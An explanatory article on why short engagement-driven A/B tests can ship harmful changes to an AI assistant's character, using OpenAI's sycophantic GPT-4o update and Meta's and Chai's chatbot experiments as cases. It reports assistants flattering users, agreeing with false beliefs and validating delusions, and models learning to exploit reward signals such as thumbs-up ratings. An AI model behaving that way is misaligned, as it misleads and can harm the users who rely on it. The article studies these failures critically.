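# Why short engagement experiments can ship harmful changes to an AI assistant's personality

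## What is an A/B test, and what does a character change alter?

An A/B test is an experiment in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave. Online businesses have used these tests for about two decades to decide which changes to release, and makers of AI assistants now do the same. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tries a new version of its model on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. In April 2025, an update to its GPT-4o model did well in one of these tests. OpenAI released the update but withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

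The update had changed the assistant's character, meaning how warm, agreeable and candid it consistently is and how readily it keeps a conversation going. Companies developed the A/B test for web pages, search results and prices. Character differs from these in ways that limit what a one- or two-week test can show.

### Random assignment and the launch decision

In the simplest A/B test, a computer randomly picks two groups of users. The treatment group gets the new version and the control group keeps the old one. Because the groups are random, large ones will be similar in age, habits and how much they already liked the product. If the groups then behave more differently than chance would explain, the new version caused the difference.

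The company wants to know an average over people. Write Y_i(1) for what user i would do with the new version, for instance 1 if she comes back a week later and 0 if she does not, and Y_i(0) for what the same user would do with the old one. The average of Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) over all users is the average treatment effect. No one can observe the same person in both conditions at once, so analysts usually estimate the effect from the group averages, as Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, set out:

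estimated effect = (average of Y in the treatment group) − (average of Y in the control group)

In an invented example, each group has 100,000 users. A week later, 40,600 of the treated users come back, compared with 40,000 of the controls, so the estimated effect is 40.6% − 40.0% = 0.6 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically stray by chance, is √(0.406 × 0.594 / 100,000 + 0.400 × 0.600 / 100,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.0 points. If analysts repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Zero lies outside this interval, so the analysts call the gain statistically significant. With only 10,000 users per group and the same percentages, the interval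 would run from about −0.8 to 2.0 points, and they could not rule out that the new version lowers the return rate.

Detecting small effects therefore requires very large groups. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a web shop whose visitors spend $1.25 each on average, with a standard deviation of $6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% change in revenue, the shop needs about 147,000 users per group. To detect a 0.02% change, which would be worth $10 million a year to a company with revenue of $50 billion, it would need 9.2 billion users per group, which is more than the world's population.

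The estimate is also only an average. In the invented example, 600 more people returned with the new version than with the old one. The group averages would be the same whether the change led 600 more users to return and drove none away, or led 1,000 more to return and drove 400 away.

Teams use such estimates, usually for several metrics at once, to decide whether to launch a change. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule behind the recommendations Spotify gives its experimenters. At least one success metric must improve, and every guardrail metric, a quantity that the change must not worsen, must pass a non-inferiority test. This test checks that any worsening is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The rule also includes tests for outright deterioration and checks that the experiment ran properly.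 In their example, the team hopes to increase the minutes of music people play, uses podcast minutes as a guardrail so that music doesn't grow at the expense of podcasts, and monitors the share of users whose app crashes.

Suppose the company in the invented case also uses the share of users who see an error message as a guardrail, and allows an increase of up to 0.2 percentage points. The share is 2.00% in the control group and 2.05% in the treatment group, and the confidence interval for the increase runs from −0.07 to 0.17 points. The whole interval is below 0.2, so the guardrail holds and the company launches. The company has learned something about errors and return visits, but the new version could also give worse advice without changing either measure.

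### What companies measure, and for how long

Engagement is how much people use a product, which a company can measure by counting return visits, messages, minutes or reactions such as a thumbs-up. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time; the 40.6% above is a retention figure. Daily active users are the people who use a product on a given day, and weekly active users are those who use it at least once in seven days. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts a person as active if they sent a message in the previous seven days. OpenAI cites record daily and weekly figures as signs of growth, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT now has more than 1 billion weekly active users.

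These counts suit a short test because they arrive quickly and software collects them automatically. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's small tests of new models look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of usage. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it doesn't judge success by time spent and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it considers returning a sign that the product is useful. That makes the return visit a proxy metric, a quantity measured early because it may indicate a later outcome. Return visits are reasonable evidence of usefulness for a tool that people drop when it fails them, but weaker evidence for a product that people might also return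 to because it praises them.

A/B tests are usually short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a 2026 workshop on long-run effects with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, reports that a typical experiment lasts between 3 days and 3 months. The length depends on users' habits. A social network may learn enough in under a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book. The report cites *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues, 2019), which drew on thirteen organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Netflix, and found that most experiments ran for two weeks or less. At least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or longer.

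Companies want quick results partly because they have so many ideas to sift through. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and Larsen and colleagues report that more than half of the ideas companies test bring no meaningful improvement.

All the workshop's participants agreed that platforms care most about long-term business outcomes, and that experiments long enough to observe these directly are not feasible. Platforms usually run a short test and extrapolate. In the standard problem Sigerson and colleagues describe, a platform changes its ranking algorithm and uses seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to predict the effect on daily active users six months later. They suggest that chatbots may pose a similar problem when the change is to the model or its instructions. These estimates are one input among several into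 a launch decision, and people still weigh costs and benefits that the metrics leave out.

### How a lab changes character

ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models, programs that first learn from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The developer then trains the model further to behave as an assistant. Most of the assistant's character comes from this second stage, called post-training.

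OpenAI describes two training steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt. The training system rates them, then updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The developer chooses the signals and how much weight to give each one.

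The choice of weights can change which reply scores higher. For example, a user might show the assistant a flawed business plan. A frank reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.84 to 0.74. With equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 0.80 to 0.75. Over many such comparisons, equal weights produce a more flattering assistant, even though nobody told the model to flatter.

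Labs can also train a personality directly, which is called character training. They do not publish the full details, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version in *Open Character Training*. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, including humorous, loving and sycophantic ones. A larger model answered prompts with those statements in view, and a small model answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then trained the small model towards the larger model's answers and away from its own. Finally, they had the small model write 12,000 texts in its new persona, made up of reflections on its own character and conversations with itself, and trained it on those as well.

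A company can change an assistant's character more quickly with a system prompt, a block of instructions placed ahead of each conversation. This needs no retraining, and OpenAI used a system prompt as a stopgap while it withdrew the April 2025 update. The effect is shallower than that of training. When Maiya and colleagues tried to break the personas with adversarial prompts, the trained personas held up better than those set by a system prompt.

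### Why one change reaches every conversation

A new character affects every reply an assistant gives, whereas a new button affects the people who see it on one screen, and its designers can list beforehand most of what it might break. When someone asked one of the small models in *Open Character Training* where to buy steroids, every persona declined to help, but the sarcastic one mocked the user's bodybuilding ambitions, the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone. To check how far such changes spread, the researchers gave the models random prompts from a collection of real conversations, told them to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had another model judge which trait they had chosen. Over 25,000 judgements per test, the models' preferences shifted across the whole range of traits. Training strengthened the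 traits that the personas' written statements called for and suppressed opposite ones.

People use products like ChatGPT for many purposes. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, which classed 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as getting a task done and 11% as expressing, a category that includes personal reflection and play. About 70% of use was unrelated to work. A change that makes the assistant warmer applies to all of these conversations, whether the user is programming, worried about a lab result or unable to sleep.

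Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the assistant's replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the result. They then asked the models questions with checkable answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 points. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone does not explain the increase in errors. Warm instructions in a system prompt had a similar but smaller and less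 consistent effect.

Researchers made these modifications themselves, and a lab that trains for both warmth and accuracy may see a smaller loss. The result still matters for testing because the warm models scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, except for one of the smallest. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have thought that only the style had changed. After its own experience in 2025, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

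### Sycophancy, delayed harm and two separate faults

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising users when the facts or their interests do not warrant it. The simplest kind, agreeing with a false belief, is easy to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues added a wrong belief to each question, such as a guess that London is the capital of France, and found that the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update also includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. For these behaviours there is often no correct answer to check against, because whether encouragement was warranted may depend on facts about the user's life that aren't in the conversation.

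Some of the damage to users is delayed harm, which appears or can be recognised only after the test has ended. Suppose the assistant tells the owner of the flawed business plan that it is brilliant, and the owner signs a lease two months later and runs out of money in the autumn. A one-week test would have recorded a thumbs-up and several return visits. Or suppose a user has begun to believe that his neighbours are spying on him, and the assistant agrees. The harm may already be under way during the test, but in the data he looks like a keen user who writes long messages.

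A test can miss such harm because of either of two faults, which need different remedies. One is that the test is too short. In the invented case, retention was up by 0.6 points after a week. If it were down by 0.5 points after six months, the company would have misjudged the change's later effect on the metric it measured. This can happen because users react strongly to something new and then get used to it, or because the effects of a change take time to build up. Measuring retention for longer would reveal the error, for instance by keeping a holdout group of randomly chosen users on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one.

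The other fault is a metric that measures the wrong thing. Suppose retention is still up by 0.6 points after six months, as the short test implied, but more of the treated users have lost money on bad plans or become more convinced of false beliefs. The launch was a mistake even though the test predicted retention correctly, and a longer test of retention would only have made the company more confident in launching. The remedy is to measure harm directly, though a week-long test would still miss harms that take months to appear.

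An experiment can be too short or use the wrong metric, and these two faults are easy to confuse. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was working on better ways to measure how useful ChatGPT is to people in the long term, beyond whether they "liked the answer in the moment". This would involve both measuring over a longer period and measuring usefulness rather than liking, and a lab could make either change without the other.

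## How did OpenAI come to ship the sycophantic GPT-4o update?

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday. It explained what had happened in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and in a longer post-mortem on 2 May. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a November 2025 New York Times investigation that relied partly on unnamed employees. The company and the employees agree on most of the sequence of events, but differ on how clearly OpenAI's own testers had warned about sycophancy and on why managers went ahead.

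### What changed in training

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, staff usually test many small post-training adjustments separately, combine them into a single model and then evaluate that model for launch.

The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user may give one when the answer fixed her spreadsheet or when it took her side in a quarrel. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable reply.

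OpenAI says its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. It believes the update's changes together weakened that signal's influence, although each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not disclose how it weighted the reward signals.

An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up this way. Suppose the original reward scores a candid reply 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.04 in favour of flattery. The candid reply still leads by 0.06 with one change and by 0.02 with two, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.02. A model trained with all three changes would therefore learn to flatter, but a team that tested each change separately would see nothing wrong, because each of those models would learn to be candid.

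OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user worsened the effects of sycophancy, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### What the four checks measured

OpenAI puts a new model through four kinds of check, and only one of them gave any warning about the April update.

Offline evaluations are sets of test prompts that staff run without involving users. They cover mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. The update generally scored well, including on behaviour, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. Researchers at the company were also studying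 related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process.

In the second check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced model designers spend a good deal of time talking to the new model. It is meant to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, and here it did. Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that none explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

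The safety evaluations could block a launch, but most of them concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested how the model answered in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It had some tests for made-up facts and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a release. For models that might be at the frontier of capability, it also checked for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The post-mortem mentions no warning from any of these tests. Tests built around malicious users are poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because a sycophantic assistant can harm a well-meaning user by agreeing with their bad idea.

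OpenAI ran the A/B test last, collecting the usual ratings, side-by-side choices and usage figures. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The post-mortem doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the size of any gain.

The ratings in that test were weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the new model to earn thumbs-ups and then used thumbs-ups to help judge it. If the model had learned to earn them by flattering people, the flattery would also have raised its score in the test. Side-by-side choices and usage were separate measurements, but users who enjoy praise may also prefer the flattering answer and return more often. OpenAI later concluded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

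### HH and the decision to launch

OpenAI internally called the version that became the April update HH. The Times reported that users in the A/B tests preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, advised against releasing it. According to The Decoder's account of the investigation, the team found that HH was too sycophantic and mostly agreed with whatever the user said to keep the conversation going. Managers approved the release anyway because they prioritized the engagement figures.

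According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the company had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", even though evaluations and A/B tests had gone well. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model, and now says this was the wrong call.

OpenAI has admitted that it added the thumbs-based reward, had no launch test for sycophancy, knew that some testers were uneasy and gave more weight to users' responses. The label HH, the increase in users returning daily and the managers' motive come from the Times's reporting. These details fit OpenAI's account, since it says it looks at usage patterns. The employees' account of the warning is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. They say the Model Behavior team identified the sycophancy before launch, whereas OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly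 flag it.

Both OpenAI and the employees had reasons to slant their accounts. OpenAI was writing days after a public embarrassment, and it is easier to excuse overruling a vague sense that something was off than overruling a specific objection. The employees spoke months later, when everyone knew what had gone wrong. Both accounts may also be accurate, if team members raised sycophancy in conversation but did not record it as a finding of the formal tests.

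The disagreement affects what OpenAI needed to fix. If the testers could only say that the model felt odd, a sycophancy test might have supplied the missing evidence. If they had named the problem, OpenAI already had the evidence, and the failure was that nobody with the power to stop the launch acted on it. In either case, a decision rule like Spotify's, with success metrics and guardrails, would probably have let HH through, because the success metrics had improved and nobody had defined a guardrail for sycophancy.

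### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In the release notes, OpenAI said that the update improved how GPT-4o saved memories and solved science and mathematics problems. OpenAI also described "subtle changes to the way it responds", which would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. OpenAI later said that it had not announced the update more prominently because it had expected the update to be fairly subtle.

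Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the update had improved both the model's intelligence and its personality. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by Saturday he had also conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering too much. Over the weekend, users posted examples on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* reproduces one in which ChatGPT told a user that a comparison with most people "almost insults the quality of mind you're aiming to develop". Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, wrote that developers were tuning models to please people at all costs, and that this was dangerous. He thought the problem went well beyond OpenAI.

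On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying, though he thought parts of it were very good (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the negative impact. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, doubted that prompting alone would be enough, because training had built the flattery into the model. Maiya and colleagues' experiments give him some support, since their trained personas resisted adversarial prompts better than prompted ones did.

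OpenAI started restoring the previous version on Monday and took about 24 hours to finish because it wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning, and Altman said paying users would get it later that day.

Public complaints exposed the problem. OpenAI says that it spent the weekend monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and that by Sunday the model was clearly not meeting expectations. But it describes no experiment that detected the sycophancy and no metric that turned negative. Six weeks later, automated monitoring did catch a smaller problem in o4-mini, another of OpenAI's models, whereas in April there had been no comparable alarm for flattery. OpenAI said in its release notes for 6 June 2025 that it was withdrawing a new version of o4-mini after less than a week. The new version was meant to improve the length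 of responses, but the monitoring had found an increase in flagged content.

The complaints don't show that most people disliked HH, because people who post about a chatbot on X are not a random sample of its users. The backlash is also consistent with the A/B result, since HH could have annoyed many users while still raising the average rating and the share of people who returned.

### Two explanations from OpenAI

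In two accounts published three days apart, OpenAI gave different explanations for the error. In its 29 April statement, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On this view, a user might enjoy the praise at first but find it hollow a few weeks later, so early approval was a poor guide to later satisfaction. The test would then have been too short to predict how the metric it measured would change.

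The post of 2 May puts more weight on missing measurements. The offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and the A/B tests lacked the right signals. OpenAI was measuring approval and usage, but it also needed to measure whether the model was misleading people or encouraging them to do something rash. Running the same test for six months would not have added those measurements.

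The public evidence is better for the second explanation. OpenAI has acknowledged that it had no launch test for sycophancy, which is enough to explain why it missed the problem when its numbers were good. The first explanation has less support because OpenAI offered no data showing that people's ratings or return visits fell as they got used to HH. The company withdrew the model within days, so nobody could see whether the gain in daily return would have faded, lasted or grown.

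### GG, the version that stayed

The rollback restored a version from late March that OpenAI labelled GG. According to The Decoder's summary of the Times investigation, GG also had problems with sycophancy. On 29 April, OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior", but a model could be more balanced than HH and still flatter people too much.

In his Sunday post, Altman blamed the last couple of updates to GPT-4o. The release notes list updates on 27 March and 25 April, and the one before those came in January, so he probably meant both GG and HH. This suggests that he had seen the problem in GG too. Two days after the post, the company went back to GG as its remedy.

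OpenAI said the March update made GPT-4o feel "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative", and early testers had told the company that the model seemed to understand better what people meant by their prompts. Nothing in the notes indicated that it had also become more flattering. The only change to GPT-4o that the notes list between the rollback and August 2025, when GPT-5 became the default, is an instruction of 12 May about when to use the image generator. The notes may be incomplete, because OpenAI admitted that its notes on the April update had left out too much, and it said in late April that it was working on more fixes. If OpenAI made no large unannounced change, though, GG was the default for four weeks before HH and for more than three months after it. HH was fully in place for about three days before OpenAI began to remove it.

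GG is better evidence than HH of the weakness of the launch process, because its milder version of the same fault drew much less attention and reached people for far longer. HH was so flattering that people made fun of it, and the chief executive had to respond within a weekend. Public complaint works as a safeguard only when a change is large and sudden enough for users to notice and discuss it. Someone who had been talking to GG since March might have come to see its manner as normal for ChatGPT.

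The A/B test has a similar limitation, because it estimates only the difference between two versions. HH's control group presumably had GG, the version then in general use. Any flattery common to both would cancel out when analysts subtracted one group's average from the other's, so even a perfect measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much worse HH was than GG. To find out whether GG itself was acceptable, OpenAI would have needed a fixed standard or an older, less flattering version for comparison.

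After the rollback, OpenAI could also treat GG as the safe choice, since it was familiar and the complaints had been about its successor. But going back to GG undid only the latest change for the worse and left the one before it in place.

### Local user preference optimization

OpenAI had brought user approval into training before April 2025, although the post-mortem could leave the impression that the practice began then. In August 2024, its release notes announced a version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users tended to prefer, according to experiments and written or spoken feedback. OpenAI said it would have liked to explain exactly how the responses differed but did not yet have good ways to measure and describe such changes. It was still willing to release the change in character because users preferred it.

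The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that training GPT-4o on what users preferred, which OpenAI staff called "local user preference optimization", had produced a large gain in daily users. The report came out during a new push for growth, after Altman had declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT even if that delayed other projects, as Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* describes. A later Journal article reported that people at OpenAI credited GPT-4o with helping to bring about big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

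OpenAI's statements support part of this. In April 2025 it said it used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply its principles. In its two accounts of the failure, OpenAI does not name local user preference optimization or say how many users any such training attracted. It is therefore unclear whether the thumbs-based reward in HH was part of the same programme or a separate addition, and the size of the gain rests on the Journal's reporting.

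The growth may also have had other causes. Over the same period, OpenAI made GPT-4o better at coding, science and reading images, and added features such as scheduled tasks. People may have come back because the assistant had become more useful. Training on their preferences could have contributed to that too, since users also prefer clear, correct and concise answers. The Journal's account adds a motive for keeping the method. If training on preferences brought in many daily users, the company had a strong commercial reason to continue and would have seen no reason to stop in the metric it watched most closely. A product team in that position would need separate evidence of harm before it reduced the weight on user approval, and OpenAI did not collect such evidence as part of its launch process in the spring of 2025.

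### How many people did the update harm?

OpenAI said that behaviour like HH's, which included reinforcing negative emotions, can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. But neither of its accounts includes a count of the users HH harmed.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, which is a rough upper limit on how many could have used the new version in the few days it was available. Many of them would have asked for something like a recipe or a line of code and been unaffected.

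Later reports of harm mostly concern GPT-4o as a whole. The Decoder, summarising the Journal, writes that doctors linked the model with psychotic delusions among users, and that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that its potential for harm was difficult to contain. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and gave declining use as its official reason. By then people had been using versions of GPT-4o for 21 months. The April update, HH, was in use for less than a week of that time, so attributing these cases to it would require knowing when each person's trouble began and which version they were using.

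To estimate HH's own effect, OpenAI would have needed two similar groups of people, one using HH and the other using GG over the same days, and a record of how each group fared afterwards. OpenAI had such groups during its A/B test, but the measures it describes were ratings, preferences and usage. Once the rollout reached everyone, it no longer had an obvious comparison group. Even a careful count of harm that weekend would have missed harm that came later. Someone whose false belief HH encouraged on the Saturday could have acted on it in June, when he would have been talking to GG.

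## What happens when one-week tests steer a character over many releases?

OpenAI has published little about the tests behind GPT-4o's successive updates, but Meta has documented a longer series in detail. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a language model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users create the characters and talk to them for entertainment and social contact. Meta developed the first seven versions before opening the product to the public in July 2024, then released the other eight by March 2025, one every three to six weeks. The team aimed to raise engagement and ran a seven-day A/B test on each of those eight.

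### One cycle of training and testing

Each cycle starts with chats from the version in use. Software filters out private or unsafe material and near-duplicates, and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators then read a conversation and choose the more engaging of two replies.

Meta uses these choices to train a preference model, which gives each reply a score r. The method assumes that annotators prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so annotators should choose a reply that scores one point higher 73% of the time. Meta also trains user-signal models on what users did. One, p(continue), estimates the probability that the user will continue the conversation within 10 minutes of a reply, and another estimates the probability of a thumbs-up.

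These scores help Meta choose examples for training the next chat model. A model writes several replies to a prompt from a real chat, and the best one goes into the training set if its score is high enough. The chat model first learns to imitate these replies, then goes through reinforcement learning, with the preference model supplying the reward. During reinforcement learning, the conversation so far stays fixed and the model writes only the next message. A reply that pleases a user now but misleads her ten messages later can therefore earn as much reward as one that helps her.

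Nie and colleagues kept p(continue) and the thumbs-up model out of the reinforcement learning reward because a chat model could exploit them. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, which the team compares with the sycophancy in ChatGPT. The team still used both signals to help rank replies for the training set, so users' approval still had some influence on the character.

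The cycle ends with the A/B test. Typically, 10% of traffic goes to the new model and 10% to the current one, and analysts compare the two groups over one week.

### Engagement breadth and depth

Meta's two main metrics are engagement breadth, which is how regularly the average user takes part, and engagement depth, which is how much the active users do. Let Y_i,d be 1 if user i engages on day d and 0 otherwise, and let S_i be the user's total engagement over the week, such as the number of messages sent. Then:

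breadth = average over all users of (Y_i,1 + Y_i,2 + … + Y_i,7) / 7

depth = (sum of S_i over all users) / (number of users with S_i above 0)

lift = 100 × (value in the test group / value in the control group − 1)

Depth is averaged over only the people who were active that week, so it can rise because casual users leave. In an invented example, 40 regular users in the control group send 24 messages each and 10 casual users send 4 each, for a depth of 20. If the new version drives the casual users away and the regular users don't change, depth rises 20% to 24, although nobody sends more messages. Breadth would fall in that case, but it rose alongside Meta's largest depth gain, so this explanation is unlikely there.

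The table gives the results for the eight versions released after launch. The win rates show how often the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, on prompts from users' chats and from in-house chats.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user chats | Win rate, in-house chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
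| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Seven of the eight versions raised breadth, by up to 8.8%, and seven raised depth, by up to 19.4%. Five of the gains on each metric were statistically significant. Six versions raised both metrics according to Nie and colleagues' own figures, although they write that seven did. Breadth fell slightly in version 8, well within the margin of error, and depth fell in version 12.

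Some of the gains had little to do with character. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which added 1.7% to breadth, about equal to that version's total gain. Version 10 let characters send pictures unasked, which the team considered the main reason for that version's rise in engagement.

### Version 12 and the cap on the win rate

Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% under the preference model when the prompts came from users' chats, but only 43.7% with in-house prompts. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the version had overfitted its reward model, meaning it had learned to write replies that scored well without being more engaging to people. They decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between win rates on the two sets of prompts as a warning.

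The results only partly support the cap. Versions 11 and 14 were among the most successful releases, yet their win rates on user chats were 66.5% and 68.1%, and Meta had already adopted the cap by version 14. The gap between each version's two win rates distinguishes version 12 more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14, and less for the others.

The A/B test worked as intended here because it caught a model that scored well in training but failed with users. The cap makes such failures less likely, but neither the test nor the cap would stop a model that engages people by flattering them.

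### What else Meta checked

Meta also used automatic safety classifiers to screen new characters, users' prompts and the model's replies. People reviewed characters that were doubtful or that users had reported. Before release, each model had to pass automated safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

For style, the team tracked the length of replies and how often they contained lists, emojis, stock phrases or long unbroken blocks of text. It also measured positive sentiment, preachiness, needless refusals and breaches of a character's instructions, and ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Several of these measures improved a great deal. For instance, the rate at which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. None of the listed measures covers agreement with false beliefs or users'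 dependence on a character.

Nie and colleagues report user outcomes only for the seven days of each A/B test, and all of those outcomes are forms of engagement. They also plot total engagement over the nine months after launch. It rose, but they caution that model updates were not the only cause, and the curve has no comparison group.

The published tests can't show whether the characters harmed or helped users, and the missing follow-up is not evidence of harm. Meta may have studied users' wellbeing elsewhere, and some people may have benefited from the characters' companionship.

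### Chai's month-long tests

Three years before Meta's report, Chai Research ran longer tests on its app, which offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, first tried each system for about 12 hours and measured average conversation length. A system that beat the previous best went on to a 30-day retention test with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

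Chai's chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send. One 30-day experiment compared three reward models against using none. The first favoured replies that would keep the conversation going, the second favoured replies that users would not replace with the retry button, and the third combined both criteria.

| Reward model's aim | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
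|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that most lengthened conversations had the smallest effect on retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the ranking is reasonably clear but not certain. The no-retry model hardly lengthened conversations, so Chai's usual 12-hour screening could have eliminated it before anyone learned that it improved retention about twice as much as the continuation model did. In this case, a longer test was enough to correct the early result.

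In a follow-up, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, tracked users of whole chat models for 30 days. They divided a model's retention on day k by the control model's to get a ratio q(k), and fitted the line

log q(k) = Δζ + Δβ log k

where Δζ is the gap at the start and Δβ is how quickly the gap changes. One model, Vicuna, started behind the control, with a Δζ of −0.4, but had the best slope of all, with a Δβ of 0.9. A test of only a few days would have mostly captured the poor start.

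Chai could not tell from the extra weeks whether users came to harm, because both studies measured only engagement. Irvine and colleagues also left conversations of more than 100 messages out of their conversation-length metric, because a few very long ones could swing the average. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of conversations on the app ran to more than 500 messages, and 0.1% to more than 5,000. The limit made statistical sense, but it removed the conversations most relevant to concerns about dependence.

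### How small changes add up

Each of Meta's A/B tests compared a new version with the one in use at the time. With this method, a trait can grow a lot over many releases even if each test shows only a small change. Suppose each release makes a character 3% more flattering on some scale, and the team investigates only changes of 5% or more. The team will never investigate, yet after eight releases the character will be 27% more flattering than the original (1.03^8 ≈ 1.27). If the team had compared each new version with the original, the change would have passed 5% at the second release (1.03^2 ≈ 1.06). Larger tests against the previous version would not solve the problem, because they would measure each 3% step more precisely and the team would still find each step acceptable.

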